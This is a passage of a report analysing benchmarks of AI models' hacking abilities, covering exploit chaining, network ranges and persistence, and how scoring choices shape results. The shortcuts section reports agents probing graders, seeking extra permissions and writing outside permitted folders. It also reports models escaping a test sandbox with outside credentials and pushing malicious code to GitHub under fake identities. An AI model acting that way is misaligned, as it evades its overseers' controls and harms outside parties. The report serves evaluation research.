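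For now, the evidence that models combine separate flaws comes mostly from companies' accounts of using them. According to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*, Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had combined low-severity bugs into working exploit proofs while examining more than fifty of Cloudflare's code repositories. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. His account is good evidence that the ability exists, but it doesn't show how often the model fails, because nobody knows how many possible chains the repositories contained.

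### Scores up to November 2026

The 28.9% for CyberGym that Zhuo and colleagues quoted is out of date. The best result in the original paper was 22.0%, from GPT-5 in 2025. By 1 September 2026, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 because the benchmark was saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate strong models.

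The figure usually cited for CVE-Bench, 12.5%, is even less informative about current systems because it comes from agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The September system card does not include the benchmark.

With protections off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of ExploitGym's original 898 tasks (17%), and GPT-5.5 did so in 120 (13%). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports its score as 341 of the 869 tasks in the current version (39%). Some tasks are unsolvable, so the model's success rate on the solvable ones is higher by an unknown amount.

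ExploitBench has not stayed difficult for as long. In May, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs, while the best publicly available model did so on one, with help from its developer's own harness. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved it in 222 of 410 runs, and thezvi says Mythos 5.2 has essentially saturated the benchmark. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had also surpassed Mythos Preview.

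The first two of those results, 18 of 41 (44%) and 222 of 410 (54%), are further apart than they look, because the paper counted a bug as solved if any of three runs succeeded, while Anthropic counted every run separately. On the bugs it solved, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of its three runs, so its share of successful runs was probably around 30%.

Developers obtain these scores with their misuse filters switched off. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's normal filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any ExploitGym task.

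The new benchmarks also showed Mythos Preview's large lead over GPT-5.5 in exploit development. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that this lead was hard to see earlier because many of the tests first used to compare the two models were close to saturated. Anthropic had the same problem when it released Mythos Preview, because no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough.

### Supplying the flaw

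An evaluator can measure exploitation separately from discovery by giving the AI a known flaw. But a large part of chaining is deciding which flaws are worth combining, and supplying one makes part of that decision for the AI.

Two of Anthropic's internal tests show how much the starting point could matter. In one, Mythos 5.1 received crashes that an earlier model had found in Firefox 147 and had to turn them into exploits. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. In the other, it received about 830 entry points into open-source programs and no clues about flaws. It caused at least a memory error in 78.7% of trials but took control of the program's execution on only 17 targets, about 2%. The targets differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the missing clues. But the Firefox result alone would give a very misleading idea of how reliably the model breaks into arbitrary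 software.

Smaller hints also help. The best system solved 16.1% of Liu and colleagues' web exploitation tasks when given only the application's address, and 33.0% with more concrete hints.

ExploitBench supplies the patch, which shows the AI where the faulty code is and sometimes includes a test that already exercises the flaw. Every model reached the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs. *ExploitBench* sensibly treats reaching that code as a baseline, since it mostly tests whether a model can read the patch.

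Supplying a flaw can also hide a model's ability to find others. ExploitGym counts an exploit only if it uses the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it did so another way, as did GPT-5.5 in 90 of its 210. Often the model had noticed a more useful flaw near the supplied one. In a few cases, it decided that the supplied flaw was a dead end and searched the program for another. An attacker building a chain needs to find extra flaws without being asked, but ExploitGym's main score doesn't count this. Wang and colleagues report the flag counts separately.

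### Switching protections off

Protections make a large difference to ExploitGym scores. Wang and colleagues took the tasks that each model had solved with protections off and ran them again with protections on:

| Model | Solved with protections off | Still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

The other four models solved none of their tasks with protections on. A benchmark without protections therefore overstates a model's ability to chain flaws, because it removes the obstacles that make a chain necessary. It can still test whether a model understands a flaw well enough to exploit it.

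Tests with "protections on" can differ in which protections they include. ExploitBench keeps V8's usual protections but runs the engine outside the browser, so the AI doesn't face the sandbox that Chrome puts around web pages. Anthropic's Firefox test also omits the browser's process sandbox. An AI with a perfect score on either test hasn't shown that it can take over a computer through a web page, because it would need another flaw or capability to get out of the browser.

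Results on V8 also don't necessarily carry over to other software. David Brumley, a co-author of ExploitBench, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that attacks on web applications might turn out differently. Scores could be higher or lower, because Chrome is exceptionally well defended but web applications fail in other ways.

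### Giving partial credit

A single pass mark can make very different models look similar. If ExploitBench had tested only whether models could trigger the flaw, Mythos Preview would have scored 37 of 41 and Anthropic's publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 would have scored 24. The next tier requires limited memory access inside V8's sandbox, which Mythos Preview achieved on 35 bugs and Opus 4.7 on 12. Outside the sandbox, the counts were 21 and 0, so Opus 4.7 could begin an exploit on many bugs but could not finish any.

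A sum of partial marks is a poor measure of chaining, however. ExploitBench allows unlimited attempts and credits the AI with every capability it shows in any of them. This lets a model develop the parts separately before combining them, as human experts do, but a model could also earn several marks from separate attempts without ever combining the parts. Reports should therefore give the average number of capabilities, which Anthropic puts at 11.80 out of 16 for Mythos 5.1, alongside the number of complete exploits.

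The strict grading, by contrast, can understate an AI's ability. An exploit that succeeds in two rounds out of three earns no credit for that attempt, though a patient attacker might still find it useful.

### Setting limits on time and effort

Long exploits take time, so a short time limit lowers scores most for the models that are best at them. Yan reports that Mythos Preview's total on ExploitGym rose from 157 to 204 when the limit was six hours per task instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour, at roughly 15. With a 30-minute limit, an evaluator would have underestimated the gap between the two models.

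A time limit also puts some companies' models at a disadvantage because they respond more slowly for reasons unrelated to skill. ExploitBench instead allows 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Successful runs with Mythos Preview typically finished between turns 110 and 200. The weaker models' failures did not cluster at the limit, so more turns alone would probably not have helped them succeed.

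Scores also depend on how much a model reasons within a turn. GPT-5's score on CyberGym rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when Wang, Shi and colleagues let it reason at length before acting. An average ExploitBench run cost about $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5, so a comparison at equal cost would have given GPT-5.5 four times as many attempts.

Some models stop long before they reach any limit. Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often concluded early on that a flaw was unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Such low scores reflect a model's persistence or willingness as well as its skill, and an attacker might be able to change the first two.

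Prompting a model to keep going has mixed effects. On ExploitBench, it raised the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained limited memory access from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, partly because more of Gemini's runs ended in technical errors. Mythos Preview ran code on 18 bugs without the prompts and 16 with them, but The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives a leaderboard figure of 21 with prompting. A difference of two or three bugs between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

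### Shortcuts through the test environment

An AI agent can also succeed through loopholes in the test. In early versions of ExploitBench, an agent could read the grader's secret values from the disk, or make V8 exit with the code that normally signals a crash. ExploitBench has since closed both loopholes. ExploitGym removes built-in commands that would have let an agent fetch the flag without exploiting anything, and restricts internet access so that agents can't look up solutions.

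An audit of 615 ExploitBench runs found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, which the AI had guessed or copied from an earlier run. Those failed because the grader changes the memory layout every round. The audit also found 19 cases in which agents tried to inspect the grader or gain extra permissions, and two in which they tried to write files outside their permitted folder. None of these attempts earned credit, but some might have counted as exploitation under a weaker grader.

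ExploitGym uses language models to catch exploits that avoid the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 successful runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. The one based on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted exploits of unrelated bugs in the other two. Both did well, but the scores for Mythos Preview relied on a Claude judge alone, and in the September system card, each model judged its own exploits. Adding a second judge from another company would be an easy improvement.

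Some shortcuts take a model outside the test environment. Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall is encouraging, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, which may explain some of the fall. Such behavior can also affect real systems. During a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the public site GitHub under fake identities, as Arghire reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

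An agent that breaks out of its container to read a flag may have combined several weaknesses, but these were in the evaluator's system, and the agent may never have touched the intended program. Counting the run as a success inflates the benchmark score, but if evaluators discard it, they lose evidence that the agent can combine flaws. The evaluator should fail the run on the original task and report the escape separately, with a list of the weaknesses the agent used.

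## Testing attack chains across a network

Taking over one machine is often only the start of an attack. The intruder who attacked the surveyors, for example, still had to get from the bookkeeper's laptop to the file server.

Separate tasks can test each action along such a route, but testing whether an AI can combine them requires a cyber range. Each step in a range depends on earlier ones, so the AI has to use what it finds on one machine when it moves to the next, and recover when something fails. It also has to choose where to spend its time, since most machines on a real network don't bring an attacker closer to the target.

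### Planning the attack and typing the commands

In 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six language models on the ten networks in the first version of MHBench. One network was based on the 2017 break-in at Equifax, an American credit agency. The Equifax attackers got in through public web servers, found passwords stored there as plain text, and used them to copy data from 48 databases.

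With only a command line, none of the models completed an attack on any of the networks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the best result, stealing a single file. With a toolkit called Incalmo, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more.

With Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level tasks: scanning the network, moving to another machine, gaining higher permissions, searching a machine for information, and copying data out. Ordinary software then runs the commands for that task. Incalmo also records what the attack has found so far, suggests possible routes, and maintains the connection to each compromised machine. MHBench probably has a zero for command and control (C2) in the matrix by Missotten and colleagues because Incalmo maintains these connections.

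*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) expanded MHBench to 40 networks. Using Claude Sonnet 4, the Incalmo system obtained at least one important file or machine in 37 of them. The best system without Incalmo, which ran the same model from a command line, did so in three.

Singer and colleagues compared the command-line system's logs with correct solutions they had written to find out why it did so badly. Depending on the model and network, between 47% and 90% of what it did was irrelevant to the attack, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no flaw. When it attempted something useful, it got the commands wrong 6% to 41% of the time. Old output also piled up, and in one run 108 commands left the model with 54,000 tokens of text, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command.

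Wrong commands explained only some of the failures. In another experiment, Singer and colleagues gave ten models a set of 19 ready-made actions, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit, and all ten failed on all ten networks. A single high-level task in Incalmo bundles many such actions, so a model using it makes far fewer decisions and has fewer chances to go wrong. Execution also mattered, since Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks tested when it had to carry out all five high-level tasks itself.

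Incalmo failed on three networks because of planning errors. Each network required one scan from outside and another from inside, and the models didn't seem to understand that the two scans could show different machines.

Anthropic acknowledges that some of Incalmo's tools were designed with these test networks in mind, so the 37 successes show what a model can do with a toolkit suited to the target. Newer models also depend less on the toolkit. Anthropic later compared two models on the same attack, each with a command line and standard tools. Sonnet 3.5 abandoned the attack during reconnaissance, while Sonnet 4.5 identified the vulnerable web application from its scan. Sonnet 4.5 could complete attacks on a minority of the networks without Incalmo. Evaluators should therefore test each new model with and without a planning layer, because its value varies between models.

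### Where runs stop on The Last Ones

The Last Ones, the 32-step range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has about 20 machines in four separate parts of a network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The AI starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending.

Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

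If the steps are independent and there are no retries, as in the earlier twelve-step example, an AI with a 95% chance of succeeding at each step would complete all 32 steps in 19% of runs (0.95³²). Completing 3 runs in 10 would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step (0.963³² ≈ 0.30).

An AI with that success rate at every step would complete about 18 steps on average (0.963 + 0.963² + … + 0.963³²), but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three full runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged nearly 18 steps each. With a constant failure rate, they would have averaged about 12.

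The failed runs therefore got further than the simple calculation predicts. Ten runs are too few to rule out luck, but results for two other models show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 runs in AISI's first report, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With a constant failure rate, that implies an average of 15 or 16 steps, but a chart described by The Decoder shows about 22. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which would imply about two completions in ten, but it had none.

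One explanation is that the early steps are easier and a few hard ones come later. Another is that the AI can keep retrying a failed step until it has used its 100 million tokens, so some runs may stop late only because the tokens run out. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress near the limit, which supports the second explanation. The pattern counts against the idea that some runs are hopeless from the start, because those runs would pull the average for failed runs below 12.

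There is also some evidence that certain steps are especially hard. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such a stall could mean the model lacks the skill for a particular step, or that it can't keep a long attack going. An evaluator could test which by starting a fresh run just before the difficult step, with notes on everything found so far. If the model then gets past the step, the length of the attack was probably the problem.

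AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a later test in which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs. In the simple calculation, that requires the success rate per step to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%, so a small gain in reliability can double the number of completed attacks.

The same report gives GPT-5.5 three completions in ten runs instead of two. This difference means very little, because three in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even the rise from three to six could therefore be partly luck.

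AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs.

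Completing all 7 steps of Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts implies a success rate of 84% per step, against 98.4% for the same model on The Last Ones. The steps in Cooling Tower must be larger, harder or both. Designers decide where one step ends and the next begins, so neither the number of steps nor the success rate per step is comparable between ranges.

### Overlooking what a machine contains

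AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, gives the AI more machines to choose from. Its post-exploitation tests use eight ranges with 156 internal machines, of which 43 are on a planned attack route and the other 113 are decoys. The AI receives the address of an entry point and must take over as much of the network as it can. Some ranges also restart machines during the attack or simulate a defender.

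GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, captured an average of 31.7% of the targets. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, excluding runs it refused to continue, and the other four systems captured between 5.7% and 13.0%.

In one task that every system failed, the attack begins at a server running Confluence, a wiki application. After taking over the server, the AI has to find login details for the wiki, then search the wiki for a second set for GitLab, where the organisation keeps its source code. It then has to read another application's code, find a new flaw and exploit it.

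The systems broke into the Confluence server but didn't search the wiki properly, so they never reached GitLab. They had completed the step that an exploitation benchmark would test, but failed to use the access they gained. An experienced intruder would have read the wiki, since people often leave passwords and descriptions of other systems there. PentestGPT-V2, an AI agent built specifically for penetration testing, failed the task for the same reason.

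Models sometimes do find such information. In another range, GPT-5.5 recovered an administrator's login from a database, used it on a website deeper in the network, and later used a key to take full control of the website's server. It then failed to find the login for the last machine on the route.

Liu and colleagues also saw systems waste many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness. They present these failures as representative cases and don't count how often each kind occurred, so it is unclear how much GPT-5.5's score would rise if it searched compromised machines more thoroughly.

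### After the first machine

Experts have to build most ranges by hand, which limits how many different routes a benchmark can include. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this work, using AI agents to join real vulnerabilities into routes across three machines. The resulting benchmark, RangeBench (August 2026), has 287 routes, each placed in networks of four different sizes, for 1,148 ranges.

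Two flaws that an attacker can exploit separately often can't be exploited one after the other. If the first only lets the attacker read files, it doesn't help with a second that requires running commands from inside the network. A firewall might also block a connection that the second exploit needs. When Jiang and colleagues combined flaws at random, 88.5% of the resulting networks passed their technical checks, but an AI with instructions could complete the attack in only 4.0%. Matching what each exploit provides with what the next one needs raised this to 43.5%. Checking practical conditions, such as the required connections, raised it to 60.0%.

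RangeBench includes only ranges that DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed with instructions, so it probably leaves out some of the harder routes. Jiang and colleagues retried 150 rejected ranges with Kimi-K3, a stronger model, and it completed 12.

The table below shows the main results. The models no longer had the instructions, but they had hints about the vulnerabilities and the passwords they needed. The last column shows the average success rate at each of the two later machines, calculated from the column before it.

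| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Finished after taking the first | Average at each later machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 73% |

Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that compromised the first machine failed to finish the attack. Jiang and colleagues call this a sustained-compromise gap. A test that ended at the first foothold would therefore overstate how often these models reach the attacker's goal.

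For all four models, the average success rate was higher at the later machines than at the first, so the gap doesn't show that continuing an attack is harder than starting one. Kimi-K3 finished 55.7% of its runs. It would have finished only 40% if its chance of success at each machine had been 73.8%, independent of the others.

Part of the explanation may be that runs that succeed at the first machine were already more favourable than the rest. Runs in which the AI refuses the task or gives up early count as failures, and many of these probably end before the AI compromises the first machine. GPT-5.6-Luna made a median of 86 tool calls per run, while the other models made between 138 and 152, so it may have scored low partly because it gave up. The later vulnerabilities may also have been easier to exploit.

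### What each score counts

The main results of these benchmarks measure different things, and some would look very different under another scoring rule:

| Benchmark | Main result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench with Incalmo | 37 of 40 networks | At least one important file or machine, in any of five runs |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs for the first Mythos Preview | All 32 steps |
| AgentCyberRange | 31.7% for GPT-5.5 | Share of targets taken, averaged over three runs |
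| RangeBench | 55.7% for Kimi-K3 | All three machines in order, in one run |

Incalmo obtained something important in at least one run on 37 of MHBench's 40 networks, but in all five runs on only 28. Even with the five runs combined, it obtained everything important on only 9. A thief who needs one customer database might care most about the 37, while a criminal who wants to lock every important machine for ransom would care about the 9.

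Counting steps gives a much higher score than counting completed attacks. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of The Last Ones, or 69%, but finished the whole attack in only 30% of its runs. A step count also gives an easy scan the same weight as a difficult exploit.

The Last Ones has nine milestones, which The Decoder reports run from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. A milestone is usually easier to interpret than "step 17", and dividing the work between two milestones into more steps wouldn't change the score. But with only nine, a model can improve considerably without reaching a new one. Evaluators should publish the furthest step reached in every run, so that readers can calculate any of these scores and see where the runs stopped.

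### Hints, limits and repeated runs

RangeBench scores fall sharply without hints. Kimi-K3 finished 15.4% of runs when given only the entry address and the goal. Adding a map of the network raised this to 20.1%, and adding the target services, their public vulnerabilities and the necessary passwords raised it to 55.7%.

AgentCyberRange shows a similar pattern, although its main score comes from the setting without hints. A map helped several systems only a little, while more concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's score from 31.7% to 46.3%. The models apparently have more trouble finding the weakness on each machine than learning where the machines are. The hints in RangeBench also remove part of the task, because an AI that receives a password doesn't have to search for it. Naming a public vulnerability may help a model recall an exploit from its training data.

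Increasing the size of the network had a smaller effect. Kimi-K3 finished 60.8% of runs in networks with about 7 visible machines and 50.2% in those with about 50, while its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177. Jiang and colleagues had set a limit of one hour, and in the largest networks the median run took between 57 and 64 minutes for the three strongest models. The time limit may therefore explain some of the fall in scores.

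AgentCyberRange also has tight limits of 500 steps and two hours for each post-exploitation task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting scores across a range of token budgets, because newer models tend to gain more from large ones.

Results also depend on how a model decides when to stop. On The Last Ones, the AI learns whether it has completed the whole attack but gets no feedback on individual steps. On MHBench, some models stopped after obtaining one important file or machine, although they could have asked Incalmo for further routes.

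Comparing models at equal cost could again give different results. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But the extra runs would help very little if they all failed for the same reason, such as stalling at the same step.

A model's results can vary a lot between runs. In one AgentCyberRange attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a messaging server with a standard hacking tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the same server. Its score rises from 31.7% to 43.9% if a target counts as taken when any of three runs succeeds. Kimi-2.6 scored 12.2% in a single run but averaged 5.7% over three. RangeBench runs each model once per range and set of hints, so it can't show how consistent a model is on a particular route. Its overall averages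 are still fairly stable because it has many ranges.

### Routes planted by the designer

The Last Ones and RangeBench each contain a planted sequence of weaknesses that leads to the goal. This makes it possible to score progress, but it also guarantees that a solution exists. On a real network, an attacker may spend days on a route that leads nowhere.

RangeBench's routes are also linear, so the AI never has to choose between two good ways forward. Liu and colleagues also warn that automatic checks can miss valid routes the designers didn't expect. The strongest recent models no longer depend on planted routes, at least in one test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which has no planted routes, in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

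*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tests choices between routes more directly. Irregular builds each scenario around an attack tree, which sets out the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. The benchmark tests an AI on single tasks, on one branch of the tree, and on a whole campaign with several possible routes. An AI that succeeds at the single tasks but fails the campaign has trouble combining tasks.

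Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents. Some include simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password. The benchmark records wrong turns, dead ends and cases where the AI acts on a false belief about the network. These records could help explain the stalls on The Last Ones, although Irregular concedes that its measure of how errors build up is still coarse. The company keeps the scenarios private so models can't be trained on them, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking them.

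Scenarios with different routes and skills are hard to compare, so Irregular rates their difficulty with a system it describes in *Introducing SOLVE+*. Before testing any AI, the designers rate each step on five skills: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, reconnaissance, staying hidden, and deceiving people. They rate a sixth skill, planning and coordination, once for the whole scenario. Ratings normally run from 0 to 10 and measure how difficult the work would be for a person.

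SOLVE+ combines the five ratings for a step, c₁ to c₅, like this:

step score = ln(exp(c₁) + exp(c₂) + … + exp(c₅) − 4)

The subtraction makes a skill rated 0 count for nothing. The exponentials let the hardest skill dominate, so ratings of 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden give a step score of only 3.2. The scores of the n steps, s₁ to sₙ, then combine in the same way, with a fifth of the planning rating, P, added at the end:

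scenario score = P/5 + ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) − (n − 1))

Irregular applied this to a ten-step exercise in which MITRE imitates a Russian espionage group. The hardest step, using stolen passwords to reach a second machine, scored 3.4, so every step was in the "easy" band, which ends at 3.9. The planning rating of 4.2 added 0.84, and the whole scenario scored 5.4, or "medium".

The formula sensibly rates a long attack as harder than any of its steps, but a single total can't show why an attack is hard. Before planning points are added, 32 steps rated 3.0 each would score 6.4, the same as one step rated 6.4. An AI that succeeded at 99% of the easy steps would complete all 32 in about 72% of runs, yet it might be unable to do the single harder step at all. Irregular calls the total coarse and reports the score for each step alongside it.

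## Testing persistence and command and control

RangeBench gives an AI one hour to attack a network, and AgentCyberRange gives it two. An attack on a real organisation can last for days or weeks, and in that time people restart machines, change passwords and install updates. The attacker has to keep access through all of this and continue directing every machine they control.

ATT&CK has separate tactics for keeping access to machines (Persistence) and directing them (Command and Control, or C2). Chen and colleagues list Persistence techniques such as creating or altering an account, adding a service that starts when the machine boots, scheduling a program to run later, and adding a component to server software.

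An attacker can have persistence without command and control, and vice versa. If the surveyors' intruder had created a spare account on the file server, that account might still have worked a month later, even if nothing on the server had contacted the attacker in the meantime. If the remote access program had run only in the laptop's memory, the intruder could have directed the laptop all afternoon but would have lost access when the bookkeeper switched it off.

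### Why most benchmarks skip this work

Persistence only matters if something threatens the attacker's access, and in most benchmarks nothing does. The test ends when the AI submits a flag or reaches its target, and the evaluator then resets the environment for the next run. Chen and colleagues point out that the AI gets the same credit in such a test for a connection that would be lost at the next restart as for lasting access.

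Often the AI doesn't have to maintain a connection either. In the MHBench experiments, the Incalmo toolkit managed the connection to each compromised machine. In a puzzle that runs in a single container, the harness passes the AI's commands directly to the target.

The difficulty of simulation also discourages designers. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) says its designers chose tasks by rating every ATT&CK technique on its relevance and on how hard it would be to simulate. They rated techniques as easiest if they needed no simulated organisation, network traffic or human behaviour. This is a reasonable way to pick a first set of 15 tasks, but a realistic test of C2 needs network traffic and someone watching it.

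### What the existing C2 tasks require

Few benchmarks cover command and control (C2). 3CB and SeCodePLT have both included tasks labeled C2 since 2024, but those tasks test very little of it.

In 3CB's C2 task, the AI has to retrieve a flag by sending a correctly formatted command to a program that already accepts hidden commands in network traffic. This tests whether it can use an unusual communication protocol, which is one real C2 technique. But the AI doesn't set up the channel, restore it after a failure, hide it or direct a second machine.

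3CB's persistence task is similarly narrow. The AI adds its own login key to a machine, then uses it to log in and read a file. Nobody restarts the machine or looks for unfamiliar keys afterwards, so the task tests whether the AI can create a new way in but not whether that access lasts.

Some evaluators who run 3CB won't get these two tasks. Its designers kept the C2 task and three others private because they worried that attackers might train AI agents on them. The persistence task was not one of those four, but it is also missing from the 11 tasks in Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. This version also limits each attempt to 10 minutes by default. Evaluators who use it can't cite the original paper to claim that they tested persistence or C2.

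*SeCodePLT* (2024) describes a more ambitious test, in which the AI tries to steal customer data from a database on an online shop's simulated network. One of the five scored stages, "C2 & Execution", requires the AI to get malware running on an employee's machine and use that machine to reach an internal server. The appendix is unclear about who writes the malware. In its description of the network, the designers supply it, but in its list of tasks, the AI has to.

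The AI passes the stage as soon as it gains access to the internal server, so the stage mostly tests lateral movement. The AI needs a working channel for long enough to get in, but the score doesn't depend on how long the channel lasts, what else the AI could do with it or whether anyone would notice.

The scores for this stage are also a poor guide to ability. In 50 runs per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 90% of the time and GPT-4o refused 10%. Neither model completed the whole attack in any of 500 further runs, and they passed an average of 0.6 and 0.68 of the five stages, respectively. Both models date from 2024, so these results are almost useless for judging current systems.

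An audit based on SeCodePLT's own description could also wrongly conclude that the benchmark tests persistence. SeCodePLT lists "Persistence and Discovery" among the attack stages its network supports, but none of the five stages it scores tests persistence.

### Restarts in AgentCyberRange

AgentCyberRange sorts its post-exploitation work into 12 categories of technique. These include persistence but not C2, and Liu and colleagues list persistence for only one of the eight ranges. Their separate analysis of how the AI systems spent their time has seven categories, none of which is persistence or C2.

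Some of the machines restart periodically, so the AI needs a way back in to keep using them. It also can't reach many machines directly and has to send its traffic through others it has already compromised. Another labeller might well call this routing command and control, as with the reverse tunnel discussed earlier. Liu and colleagues supply the tunnelling tools and brief instructions, so the AI mainly has to decide where to use the tools and notice when they stop working.

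The scoring doesn't measure any of this directly. The AI proves that it has taken a machine by leaving a file there, and once the grader finds the file, the AI keeps credit for that machine even if it later loses access. Losing access lowers the score only if the AI needed that machine to reach others. To measure persistence, the grader could check which machines the AI can still control at the end of the run.

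### Persistence on its own

CyberPersistBench, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, tests persistence much more thoroughly. The AI starts with limited access to a machine that an attacker has already compromised, so a model that is bad at breaking in can still show whether it is good at staying in. The 203 main tasks fall into seven categories:

| Category | Tasks | What restores the attacker's access |
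|---|---|---|
| Accounts and logins | 25 | A login that still works |
| Services | 24 | A service manager that restarts the program |
| Scheduled and event triggers | 27 | A set time or a particular event |
| Startup | 27 | The start of a machine, user session or program |
| Application components | 46 | A server application that loads an added component |
| Control and orchestration | 38 | Management software that recreates missing containers |
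| Execution-flow hijacking | 16 | A legitimate program that loads the attacker's file |

Chen and colleagues define each task by four parts:

T = (c, e, g, V)

Here c is what the AI starts with, including its account and permissions, and e is the state of the machine. The goal, g, includes keeping the machine's legitimate services working. V is the evaluator's sequence of checks. The AI receives c, e and g but never sees V, so it can't prepare for the exact checks. It does know from the prompt that its access must outlast its current foothold and certain restarts.

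In most tasks the AI has to keep a harmless program running, and in others it has to keep a working login. It doesn't handle real malware. When it has finished, the evaluator revokes its original access and then, depending on the task, kills processes, restarts services or reboots the machine. After each disruption, the evaluator creates a new random value and looks for evidence that contains it, so that old log entries can't count as proof that the program or login still works. The evaluator also checks that the operating system or application restarted the program in the intended way, because a simple loop left running in the background doesn't count.

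The table shows how far five models got in the same harness. Each figure is a percentage of the 203 tasks, and the levels are cumulative.

| Model | Valid files | Registered with the system | Working | Survived loss of first access | Recovered from service restart | Survived final restart | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.9 | 56.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 42.4 |
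| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.1 | 49.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 42.4 | 40.9 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | 50.2 | 44.3 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 37.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.6 | 43.3 | 35.5 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 32.5 | 31.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.8 | 36.0 | 29.1 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.1 | 27.6 |

The full success rate is lower than the survival rate because Chen and colleagues reject runs that damage legitimate services or leave conflicting processes behind. This rule is sensible because an intruder who breaks a company's website to keep access to its server would probably attract attention.

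Most of the models' failures happened before the evaluator disrupted anything. GPT-5.6-Sol had a working foothold in 48.3% of tasks and still had it after every disruption in 44.8%, so about 93% of its working footholds survived. The other four models kept between 92% and 97% of theirs. A much simpler test that ended once the foothold worked would have ranked the five models in almost the same order.

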